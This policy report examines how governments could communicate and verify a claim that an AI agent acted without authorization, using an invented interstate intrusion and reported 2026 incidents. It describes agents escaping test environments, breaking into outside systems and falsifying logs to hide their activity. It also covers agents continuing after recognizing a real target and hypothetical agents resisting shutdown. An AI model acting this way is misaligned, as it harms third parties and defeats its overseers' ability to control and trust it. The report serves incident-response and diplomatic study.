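# When a state says its AI agent acted without authorization: making, checking and answering the claim in a crisis

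## What the claim says and which channels could carry it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser, a command line or passwords to other systems. Companies use agents to write software and to look for weak points in computer networks, and government hackers use them to break in. Because agents choose their own steps, they sometimes do things nobody asked for, including on other people's computers. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its agents had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

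Australia is an ally of the United States, but between rivals the same kind of intrusion could look like the start of an attack. The government on whose side the agent was running would have to explain the intrusion, and it would likely say that an AI agent exceeded its instructions or acted without authorization. This report calls that statement the claim. The claiming state makes it, and the affected state, whose systems or interests were harmed, has to decide how to respond.

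A state that receives the claim may have to decide quickly whether to believe it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals on this problem in September 2026. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the US or Chinese government might have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

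In an invented case with lower stakes, the armed forces of State A run an agent on a closed test network to find weaknesses in a copy of the monitoring software that electricity companies use. One night an electricity company in State B, a rival of State A, finds an intruder that has been in its network for nineteen hours. The intruder has copied maintenance files and locked the company's engineers out of a monitoring server for forty minutes. The power stays on. State A then tells State B that the intruder was an AI agent that had exceeded its instructions.

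That sentence could be true, false or half true, and it fits several quite different stories about what happened that night.

### The agent, its operator and its mandate

The operator is the person, unit or company that gave the agent its task and ran it. In the invented case, the operator is a military unit. The mandate is everything the operator gave the agent: its task, permissions, tools and stated limits.

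The mandate includes more than the written order, which causes much of the trouble with the claim. Suppose State A's unit wrote "find weaknesses in the monitoring software" and left a working internet connection on the test machine. The order doesn't mention State B, but the connection gave the agent a way out of the test network. If the unit never wrote down that the agent must stay on that network, only the officers knew of that limit. State A could truthfully say that it never told the agent to enter State B, and State B could truthfully answer that State A had given the agent everything it needed to do so and forbidden it nothing. An affected state that hears "it exceeded its instructions" should therefore ask what the instructions were and what else the agent was given.

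In this report, an agent is uncontrolled when it acts outside its mandate in a way its operator did not intend or could not promptly stop.

### What "rogue" runs together

Officials and journalists tend to call such an agent "rogue". The word can mean at least three different things, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

The claim can mean that the agent went beyond its instructions. Someone with the full record could in principle settle this by comparing the mandate with what the agent did, without knowing anything about the government's intentions.

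The claim can also mean that nobody authorized the act, which is a statement about people. State A's duty officer might notice the agent inside the electricity company after two hours, find the maintenance files interesting, and let it carry on for another seventeen. The agent would have gone beyond its instructions, but for those seventeen hours it would have had a person's permission. Or a colonel with no power to order operations abroad might write the task himself and name the company as the target. The agent would then be doing exactly as instructed, and the ministry could still truthfully say that it had authorized nothing.

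The remaining statement, that nobody could stop the agent, concerns the means of control, that is, whether the operator was watching the agent and could cut it off. People can lose control of a program they released on purpose. In November 1988 a student deliberately released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that reached thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of all those then on the internet. He had not intended that result, and he had no way of calling the worm back.

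An affected state uses the three for different purposes. Whether the agent could be stopped affects what the state does in the next hour, because an agent that is still loose has to be shut out whatever anyone intended. Whether the agent was authorized affects the decision to retaliate. The gap between the instructions and the conduct mostly helps the state judge whether the same thing will happen again. A claiming state that says only "our agent went rogue" has answered none of these questions, and it may not yet know the answers.

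### How an operator loses control

There are three main routes.

Misalignment means that the agent pursues something other than what its operator meant, even though nothing has broken in the ordinary sense. The cause may be how the developer trained the model or how the operator worded the task. State A's agent might treat "find weaknesses in the monitoring software" as its whole job and the live system in State B as a better test subject than the copy.

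Sabotage means that someone else steers the agent. An insider or a foreign service might tamper with the model, slip instructions into material the agent reads, or seize the machines it runs on. To the operator, this can look just like misalignment until someone finds the tampering.

An operator may run dozens or hundreds of agents that pass tasks and messages to one another. If one agent makes an error, others may treat it as an instruction and build on it, until the group does something that no single agent would have done. An investigator who looks for the agent that disobeyed may not find one.

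All of these differ from the most alarming kind of loss of control, in which agents keep themselves running without any operator, on computing power they have bought or stolen, and resist attempts to shut them down. Such an agent would have to find money and machines, hide from several parties at once and keep pursuing a purpose of its own, which early versions are unlikely to manage. A claim made in the near future will more probably concern an agent that strayed for some hours and stopped when its operator shut it down. That gives the claiming state less of an excuse, since it had the means to stop the agent.

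### Autonomy is no sign of lost control

As a documented case shows, a person could have been in charge of the intruder even if it worked for nineteen hours without a break, faster than any human team. State B's investigators might mistakenly conclude from its pace and endurance that no one was.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, detected two months earlier, that used agents built on its Claude models. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group aimed the agents at about thirty targets around the world, and the agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by themselves. People made the key decisions, choosing the targets and approving the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the selection of data to take. By Anthropic's account, the agents were highly autonomous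 and also under control, in the sense that they did what their operators wanted.

The agents in the campaign also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so an agent's errors are no more proof of lost control than its speed is. The operators lied to the model, telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anyone who read only the instructions would have thought the test was innocent. So a state that produces a harmless-looking task description has not shown that its operators meant no harm.

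Google's November 2026 report of a fully automated attack raises the same issue, with humans further removed from the operation. Full automation means that no human carried out the steps, but someone may still have picked the target, written the task and waited for the results. Only facts about that person would show whether anyone had lost control. Deliberate attackers also have a reason to avoid intervening, since each intervention risks leaving a trace that leads to them. An intrusion with no visible human involvement is therefore compatible with both an accident and careful planning.

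### The explanations State B has to tell apart

Sisson's proposals, as The Straits Times described them, cover autonomous systems that malfunction, exceed their instructions or are compromised. The affected state might struggle to tell any of these from an ordered action. Sorting the possibilities by what the other government intended is more useful to the affected state, because it will respond to that intent. The table applies five explanations to the invented case.

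| Explanation | What State A intended | Did the agent leave its mandate? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordered operation overran | To enter the company's network, but to do less there | Yes, partway through | In part |
| A test or routine task spilled out | To stay on its own network | Yes | Yes |
| A private company's agent did it | Nothing; the government may have heard of it from State B | Only the company can say | Possibly, at second hand |
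| A third party took over the agent | To stay on its own network | Yes, on the third party's orders | Yes for State A, but somebody did order the act |
| A deliberate act with a false explanation | What the agent did | No | No |

The overrun is the awkward case because the state can mislead without lying. Suppose State A ordered its agent to copy the maintenance files quietly, and the agent locked the server on its own initiative. "Our agent exceeded its instructions" would be accurate, but it would leave out the espionage. A government would be tempted to admit the overrun and keep quiet about the operation it had ordered. Overruns have happened in cyber operations before. NotPetya, the malware that the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, struck Ukraine in 2017 and then spread to companies around the world, probably much further than whoever launched it had expected.

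When the agent belongs to a private company, the government may know less about what happened than the affected state does. It will be passing on what the company has told it, perhaps after the company has talked to its lawyers. In a takeover, a state or group that wanted two rivals to quarrel could use one rival's agent against the other, and both governments could be sincere but mistaken.

State B can observe nearly the same evidence on its own machines in every row of the table: the addresses the commands came from, the tools, the timing and the missing files. From these, State B can infer that an agent was probably at work and perhaps whose infrastructure it used. Most of the facts that distinguish the rows are in State A, so State A's government has to communicate the claim to State B's, and the choice of channel matters.

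### The older hotlines

Washington and Beijing already have two emergency lines. The Beijing–Washington hotline connects the two governments at the top, and the Defense Telephone Link connects their defence establishments. After the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that both lines have serious defects for this purpose. They offered their recommendations as provisional.

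A call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice. If State A had requested one the minute its agent escaped, the line would have opened 29 hours after the agent finished. American calls on the hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the Defense Telephone Link dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023, though it did not formally suspend the link either time. After the Pelosi visit, it cancelled the military talks that surrounded the link, and Karson and Koh judge that this made the link unusable in practice.

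In 1999 and 2001, the government that did not pick up was the one with the grievance. An affected state that is about to hear the claim also has a grievance, and not answering is an easy way to show anger. A faster telephone would not solve this. Karson and Koh propose using the line regularly when nothing is wrong, so that answering becomes routine and refusing to answer becomes a bigger step. This seems sensible, though the older lines give no evidence that it would work in a real quarrel.

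They also note that the people on these lines lack the technical knowledge to judge what an AI incident means, and that the two governments have no shared definitions. A duty officer would struggle to explain the difference between a misaligned agent and a hijacked one, through an interpreter, to someone who suspects an attack.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September 2026, and late the next evening the White House published a fact sheet on the outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It contains only a few sentences on AI, which The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the two countries "established" a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange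 due by November, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

The Chinese foreign ministry's version, which The Straits Times quoted, is nearly the same. It says the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits. In both versions, the incident channel had yet to be set up.

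The two texts use different terms. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Beijing kept the old term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that when journalists asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of agreement. Since Trump uses SI as a new name for all AI, both governments probably mean the same systems. Still, an official who wanted to avoid calling could argue that a modest agent on an ordinary model was not "super intelligence", so there was no duty to call. A definition would prevent this argument, but neither text has one.

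China's Commerce Ministry gave details of how the dialogue is organized that the leaders' texts lack. Vice Premier He Lifeng and U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, and they held a first session during the talks of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, published the same week, instead placed the inaugural talks in November. The White House's phrase "the next exchange" fits the Chinese account better. Yeni Şafak also reported Bessent's view that the talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable autonomous agents, which is the closest either side has come in public to naming the situation in the invented case.

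On 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) described the channel as still a plan on that date. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the warnings as covering incidents that involve a side's own models. If the governments understand the channel that way, State A could use it to make the claim, but it is less clear that State B could use it to ask, "Is this yours?"

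### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent afterwards told CNBC, as quoted by Rediff (2026), that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

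No written statement from the talks contained the agreement that Bessent described, according to VOA, the American government broadcaster. The Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned human control of AI in general terms but not limits on military systems, according to Volný's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would check compliance.

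If two states have an unwritten understanding that no agent may carry out a major military action by itself, a state that truthfully says "our military agent did this without authorization" is admitting that it broke that understanding. A state that deliberately ordered the same intrusion, with a human at the keyboard, would not have broken it, so the honest state would have more to explain on this point. How much this matters depends on what counts as a major military action, and the invented intrusion might well not qualify.

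### What the governments have left open

A duty officer would most want to look up what triggers the channel, who operates it and how quickly each side must respond. On 26 September, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what notice each side would give. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Any deadline for replying would be part of what follows an alert. Press accounts of Shenzhen, two days later, covered military decisions and did not fill these gaps. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November.

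The sources describe the trigger differently. Both summit texts refer to "incidents", Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", and UDN's report describes a channel for major emergencies. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property so badly that it requires an urgent large-scale response. State A's agent, which copied some files and froze a server for forty minutes, would not meet that definition, yet two suspicious governments could badly misread such an event. A threshold based on damage will miss cases in which the danger lies in how the event is interpreted. A better trigger for the claim would be whether the other side could reasonably take the event for an attack.

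There is also disagreement about who should answer. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies on both sides, because military contacts are the first to suffer when political relations worsen. They suggest the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's technical body for testing AI models, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. The history of the Defense Telephone Link supports Karson and Koh's view. But in the invented case, a military unit operates the agent and holds the record of what it did on military machines. A civilian line would need a fast and practised route to that unit, or the official answering the call would have no information to give. The existing arrangement,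 led by a treasury secretary and a vice premier who also handle tariffs, has no such route that is publicly known, and a trade dispute could disrupt it.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that a hotline could be a step in the right direction. But if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, "it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way. Karson and Koh's design would limit the channel to technical facts, exclude attribution, and send clearly adversarial incidents that are attributable to a state through other mechanisms. This restriction is meant to keep disputes off the line, and it would probably work for a malfunction that both sides recognize as one. The claim, however, concerns an event that the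 claiming state calls a malfunction and the affected state may call an attack, so the two would have to agree on which it was before they knew whether they were using the right channel. State B would first want to know whether State A ordered the intrusion, which the design does not allow them to discuss on the channel.

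## Finding out what one's own agent did

On the first morning, State A's government may not know whether anyone ordered the intrusion. It can truthfully say "our agent exceeded its instructions" only once it knows that the agent belonged to it or to a company under its jurisdiction, and what the operator had told the agent to do. Until then, the claim is a guess, even if it later proves right.

Nearly all the evidence on how long it takes to find out what one's own agent did comes from companies and their agents. There appears to be no public case of a state telling a rival that an agent of its own armed forces or intelligence services acted without authorization. The closest case is from Britain, where the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in its tests had taken unauthorized and potentially harmful actions against real people, according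 to Cai in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. A government ran those agents, but OpenAI and Anthropic had built the models, and no rival had to decide whether to retaliate.

### Four incidents and their dates

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems, on machines it believed it had cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its internal systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

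In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was looking for public figures on spending on skin medicines in Victoria. When the normal route failed, it found a weakness in the government's Medicare statistics portal and opened internal files, but no individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* dates the intrusion to 18 June.

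Anthropic's incidents also happened during security tests, in which the company had set its Claude models to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in three separate tests a model reached the real internet and broke into a real organization's systems.

No one has confirmed who operated the agents in the fourth incident. Transluce, a research firm, found traces of AI agents trying, and apparently failing, to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada, according to Business Standard's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website*.

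| Target and operator | Act (2026) | Operator's discovery | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face; OpenAI | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal; OpenAI | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 or 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| Three organizations; Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, though one organization was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
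| Library and Archives Canada; operator unknown | 28 May and 9 June | None confirmed | 28 September, by Transluce | 30 September, by Transluce |

The first row lists two dates for OpenAI's discovery. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted the company to odd behaviour by agents inside its own network, but nothing then pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day.

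Australia waited 84 days to be told. OpenAI took roughly two months to notice what its agent had done and nearly four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia. TechRadar's article dates the discovery to mid-August in one place and July in another, and the earlier date would make the delay in telling Australia longer. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident publicly in New York, on Wednesday according to Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026) and on Thursday according to Jones (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*. The difference probably reflects time zones.

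### Matching the evidence to a run

An operator usually starts an agent many times, and each attempt at a task is called a run. The operator's first job is to find out which run, if any, did what the victim saw.

OpenAI's investigators discovered that its agents had been using somebody's account on an outside storage service. The files there included passwords and access keys for Hugging Face, so on 20 July OpenAI contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intruder in its own systems. Its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company needed the other's evidence to be sure of the connection between OpenAI's agents and the intruder.

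Several days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in affected any of OpenAI's data. The technical report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement. On either date, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack.

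Rivals would find this step much harder. Hugging Face told OpenAI which keys it had cancelled and which accounts it had seen. State B would hesitate to share similar details with State A because they would show how well State B can watch its own networks. But State B could reveal less and still get a match. In the invented case, it could share the exact minutes when the engineers lost and regained their monitoring server, and State A could search its transcripts for a run that issued commands at those times. State A could also search for the stolen maintenance files if State B shared their fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the files' contents that identify them without revealing what they contain.

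Addresses in the victim's logs are a less reliable guide. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly through bystanders' accounts and machines, and early public descriptions of who else was involved were partly wrong. On 30 July Hugging Face clarified that the maintainers of the test OpenAI was using had played no part, and that an unknown third party had set up one of the outside systems, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. If State A's agent had passed through a rented server in a third country, State B might suspect that country first.

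An operator can find incidents in its own records without any evidence from a victim. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It started on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so its records had existed for about three months before anyone looked. A state whose units keep transcripts could also search them within days, and it would be foolish to wait for an accusation before starting.

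### Stopping the agent and its copies

When a run is probably the source, the operator should stop it without waiting for complete proof. The operator should also stop every other copy of the model that has the same task or could access the same stolen passwords.

At OpenAI, responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Over the following hours they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down 311 storage areas that the agents had used to pass messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then found one more little-used copy from the family and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the first shutdowns.

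Shutting down the agents does not remove what they left behind. On 19 July, in a separate test, a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to regain control of a server inside the company. This did not require any run of the first model to be active.

State A could therefore stop its agent at the nineteenth hour and still have the electricity company's passwords saved where another of its agents might find them. State A's unit has to search its storage for them. State B should change the passwords whichever explanation it believes.

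### Preserving the records

Stopping an intruder and wiping the machines it compromised can destroy the evidence of what it did. OpenAI wiped or rebuilt many of its machines, but it first preserved the files from the outside storage account, which included the Hugging Face keys. If its staff had emptied the account to protect whoever owned it without saving the files, they might have lost the clue that connected the two investigations. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, could also examine the surviving records when they reviewed the agents' behaviour.

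The operator also has to ask whether the agent could have altered the records. On 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. The technical report does not describe any tampering with that tool. Still, an operator in this position would do well to rely first on copies of the records kept on machines the agent never reached.

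An investigation can also depend on how long other organizations keep their records. Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* reports that the agency, CERT-In, has advised organizations to keep security logs for at least 180 days. That period looks about right given the dates in the table. Transluce told Canada about the 28 May attempt 123 days after it happened, by which time a website that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had nothing left to check. Transluce's own evidence came from a third party, the Portuguese national web archive, which had captured 899 requests to the Canadian library's search service. An operator investigating its agent's conduct should write early to any service the agent passed through, before that service routinely deletes its logs.

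### Recovering the mandate

Asking the people who instructed an agent isn't enough to establish what its mandate was. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, and neither company knew this until the July review. Everyone involved could have described the mandate in good faith and been wrong. To recover it, an investigator has to test the machines' actual connections and permissions as well as read the instructions.

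In that case, the claim that the agent exceeded its instructions would have been doubtful. The operator told Claude to break into a system and find the hidden information, and set no limits on where it should look. The agents did what their operator had asked, but to the wrong people's computers. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the facts it published mostly support that conclusion.

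In all four of its runs against one organization, an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, recognized that the system was real and continued. A newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was unrelated to the exercise. So the transcripts can matter even when the instructions turn out to contain nothing on the point. If State A's agent had noted in its written reasoning that it was inside a working electricity company, and continued, State A's government would need to know that before describing the event as a configuration error.

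Sometimes nobody wrote down a limit on what the agent was allowed to do. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website* reports that OpenAI's agents probed U.S. government websites, and that the company said this was mostly routine work, such as fetching public web pages, that had gone too far.

A government that runs a company's model may also end up arguing with the company about what the agent was authorized to do. The British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to Mugglehead, Anthropic responded that the institute had tested under permissive conditions, with many safeguards removed and no limits on how the models could use the internet. The developer would rather blame a careless test than its model, while a military unit in State A would rather blame the model than its own handling of it. State A's investigators should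 secure the transcripts and the machine settings before they hear from either.

### Who approved it

Nobody at OpenAI approved a break-in at Hugging Face, but its staff made a series of decisions that allowed one, several of them despite warning signs. The company had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full abilities. On 27 June an alert showed agents scanning the internal research network. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. They let the security tests resume on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

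A rival would examine decisions like these closely, because letting a misbehaving agent continue can look like permission, as with the duty officer in the invented case. State A's investigators need to know who wrote the task, who left the test machine connected to the internet, who received alerts during the nineteen hours, and what each of them did next. They should also find out whether anyone later opened the copied maintenance files, because the claim would be hard to make credibly if State A's intelligence analysts had read them and written a report.

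Someone outside the unit needs to ask these questions, partly because its officers may be protecting themselves. An organization's leaders may also sincerely tell a minister that nobody knew, and be wrong. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the July alerts arrived, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant those messages were.

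### Looking for other victims

The victim who complains is usually not the only one. In Anthropic's four runs against one organization, the agents gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another test, the agent published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them was at a security company the agent had no information about. An operator that checked only the agent's chosen targets would have missed that company.

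OpenAI's list of victims grew for months. In a 28 July update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used exposed passwords on four accounts at four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and on a few more accounts in other tests. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that in early September outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. After the Medicare notice, the list came to include a crime-mapping tool and a health reporting system in two Australian states, and later a fire-history service. By the time Live Science wrote about the case, OpenAI had acknowledged effects on dozens of third parties.

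This kind of correction embarrasses a company, but it would do more harm to a state that had claimed its agent acted without authorization. If State A admitted to one intrusion, and State B's engineers found the same agent's traces at a water utility a week later, State B would have good reason to suspect that State A had admitted only what State B already knew. So before State A describes the incident as a single event, it should search every run that had the same set-up, including the runs that seemed to go well. Agents that finish their tasks draw less scrutiny, and the Medicare agent was doing a task that nobody had reason to worry about.

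### When nobody can identify the operator

The steps so far assume an operator who is investigating. In the Canadian case, the operator may be unable to tell whether the agent was its own. Transluce noted that the tactics matched earlier activity from about the same period that it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. OpenAI replied that it knew of reports of its models trying to reach public information on Canadian government websites, that it was reviewing the findings, and that it had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. Canada's cybersecurity centre found no sign that anyone had got in. Four months after the first attempt, the victim, an outside investigator and the most likely operator had all looked into it, but none had publicly established whose agent it was.

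Later intrusions gave Canada more reason for doubt. On 30 November its government announced that it had detected unauthorized activity involving AI tools in its networks, and that a breach discovered five days earlier had hit the foreign ministry's system for export permits. It called the threats malicious and did not name the attackers, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Britain's prime minister reported an AI-enabled attack on his government's welfare department the same day, and the European Commission had been dealing with another since October. None of the three described what happened as an agent straying from a test.

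While deliberate attacks continue, a rival that answers "we are still checking whether it was ours" will sound evasive, even though that may be the honest answer for weeks. An operator can rule itself out quickly only if it has recorded all its runs and kept the records searchable.

### Who learns first

Four days before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. Hugging Face could not yet identify the model behind the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, and it accused nobody. Yet its investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server. A government that found a rival's military server in its logs would probably not wait for the rival to contact it. State B might publicly accuse State A on the second day, when State A's ministry had asked its commanders and heard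 that no operation was under way. The ministry would issue a sincere but false denial, and would have to retract it when it found the agent run. After that, State A would find it much harder to convince others that the agent had acted without authorization.

Other victims had not noticed the intrusions, including the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach by 30 July. In October CERT-In reported that AI companies had told it of agents breaking into Indian organizations' live systems during tests. No affected organization had detected an intrusion, and the AI companies had raised the alarm in every case, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). CERT-In did not name the companies or the organizations.

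A company's own government may first learn of an incident from a foreign government. Anthropic's account of whom it told in July lists its testing partner, the affected organizations and the operators of the software registry, but no government. That is ordinary practice when a company finds a security problem. But if one of the three affected organizations had been an electricity company in a rival state, it would have told its own authorities, who might then have confronted the US government before Anthropic had told it anything.

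CERT-In has asked developers to report unauthorized activity by their tools immediately, which helps the affected state. A state claiming that its agent acted without authorization needs the same report at the same time from companies under its own jurisdiction, and it needs to know whom to call at the company for the transcript. But a company has a reason to say less, or to report later, if it expects its government to delay the warning for diplomatic reasons or to use the report against the company. A government could reduce that worry by promising not to hold up a company's notice to the victim, and it would give up little by doing so, since the victim usually has to act on the information anyway.

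News can also reach a government without reaching the people who decide. OpenAI sent its Medicare notice to the address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, uses for reports of security flaws. Jones reported that the agency told the prime minister's office by 15 September, five days after the notice. That delay did little harm between allies and over statistics files, but the whole intrusion in the invented case lasted nineteen hours.

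## Writing the first notice

State A's investigators will need weeks to answer the questions that State B asks on the first day. An official in State A has to write to State B anyway, after reading part of the transcript and before interviewing most of the officers.

In the invented case, State A's unit cut its agent off after nineteen hours, at 23:00 universal time on a Monday. That night, the unit read the transcript and found that the maintenance files from the electricity company had contained a contractor's password. The agent had used it to enter a water utility in State B and reach its control network, through which engineers run the pumps and valves. State B knows about the breach at the electricity company, but as far as State A can tell, nobody at the water utility has noticed anything. The hours below count from the cutoff.

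### Early with gaps or late with facts

In their agreement of 30 September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" is useful to a drafter because it made the duty begin before anyone knew whether a machine had failed or an officer had disobeyed, so neither government could cite its own investigation as a reason to wait. The government that owned the weapon also had to try at once to make it harmless.

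*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes an AI version of the 1971 agreement. In one of its scenarios, an autonomous American system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the system is doing is unintended. Such a message contains almost no facts, but it is worth sending because the system is still moving.

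States worked out a fuller procedure after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not announce until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, adopted that September, divides the notice into two steps. A government must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk what kind of accident has happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send further details, "as then available", and keep adding to them. These details include the "assumed or established" cause, so a government can send a guess as long as it labels it as one.

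A notice that rests on one transcript may name the wrong machine or the wrong victim, and a state can't easily take back an admission that the agent was its own. The transcript may also be unreliable. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An official who waited a day for records from machines the agent never touched would write a better notice, but State B would spend that day guessing. India took two days to acknowledge the missile it had accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, and by then Pakistan had already announced it publicly.

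*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would give governments 48 hours to report a serious incident. That is too long for the proposal's main stated aim, preventing escalation and further damage, though it would suit a system for learning from failures. In the invented case, the water utility would keep using for two days a password that State A knew an agent had stolen.

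### What belongs in it

The 48-hour proposal calls for a short summary that describes the model, the nature of the failure, whether the operator has contained it, its effects and the follow-up. Article 5 of the 1986 convention has a longer list, written for radioactive releases, most of which can be adapted to AI agents.

| What the 1986 convention requires | An equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
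| Time, location and nature of the accident | When the agent was active, in which networks, and what it did there |
| Facility or activity involved | The machine, its operator and the task |
| Assumed or established cause, and foreseeable development | Why the operator thinks the agent left its test network, and whether it is still active |
| Characteristics of the release | The passwords, weaknesses and tools that the agent used |
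| Weather conditions | Shared suppliers or accounts through which the agent could have reached others |
| Results of environmental monitoring | What the search of transcripts and storage has found, and how much is left to search |
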